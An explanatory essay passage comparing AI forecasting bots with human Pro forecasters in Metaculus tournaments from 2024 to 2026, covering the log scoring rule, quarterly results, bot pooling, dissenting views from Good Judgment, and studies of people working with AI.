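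It then compared the two teams. When the answer to a yes-or-no question was yes, the bots scored

100 × ln(*b*/*p*)

where *b* is the probability the bot team gave to yes and *p* is the probability the Pros gave. When the answer was no, the formula used the probabilities of no. Suppose the Pros said 60% and the bots said 50%. The bots would lose 18 points if the event happened and gain 22 if it didn't.

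| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A 20-point lead is like giving the correct answer a 60% chance when the other team gives it 49%. The summer lead of 0.26 points is like 60% against 59.8%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. But the published figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so a tie in one tournament doesn't prove that the teams are equal.

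The best individuals were still human. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Different people built most of the bots, and the bots gathered and combined information in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show how well ten copies of the best bot would do. The bots' errors were probably still related, because many used the same underlying models. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring round and found that nine of the ten highest-placed respondents had used GPT-5.4.

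Pooling helped the bots only up to a point. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros by itself, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. The bots didn't work together, so the effort of communicating can't explain why larger teams did worse. The weaker bots pulled the median in the wrong direction.

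The Pros were more fully a group. In the spring, they could read one another's forecasts and comments, and they had three days for each question. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. These differences make the bots' near tie more impressive, but the Pros' individual scores also partly reflect their colleagues' input.

Other evidence suggests that AI has nearly caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another benchmark to compare AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When he wrote in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest. He works with Preseen,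 a company that makes forecasting bots.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says that language models haven't matched the company's forecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their predictions about the US central bank in response to the news, and they were right.

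An AI that is only as accurate as a team of human forecasters still has a large practical advantage. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Someone with hundreds of questions could afford to put all of them to an AI, but only a few to a human team.

### People equipped with AI

The strongest human competitor to a digital mind may be an organisation that uses AI. In a 2025 experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals work on product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it, and teams with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas.

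A team of people and AI can do worse than its strongest member. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt performance when the AI was better. A person who can't tell when the AI is right will sometimes overrule it by mistake.

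The same pattern could appear in forecasting as AI improves. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". This is the company's position, not a test result, and the company has a commercial interest in it.

The Metaculus results allow a rough estimate of what the simplest mixed team would have achieved in 2026. Suppose someone had averaged the Pro team's probability with the bot team's on every question. An average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the midpoint between their scores, and it does better the more they disagree. If *d* is the bots' score on a question divided by 100, the mixed team's average score against the Pros is roughly

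100 × (average of *d* / 2 + average of *d*² / 8)

In the spring, the average of *d* was −0.0125, and the published margin of error implies that *d* was typically about 0.18 in size. The mixed team would therefore have finished about 0.2 points behind the Pros and one point ahead of the bots. In the summer, the two teams' scores seem to have differed more from question to question. If that round used about a hundred shared questions, as the spring one did, the mixed team would have finished about a point ahead of both. These differences could be due to chance, so averaging seems to improve the score little more than choosing the better team would. People and bots might do better if they discussed each question, but they might also persuade one another to abandon good forecasts.

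It is less clear how people and AI compare on questions that are harder to score. Alexander's example is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between two policies needs forecasts like this, but only one policy will go ahead, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.
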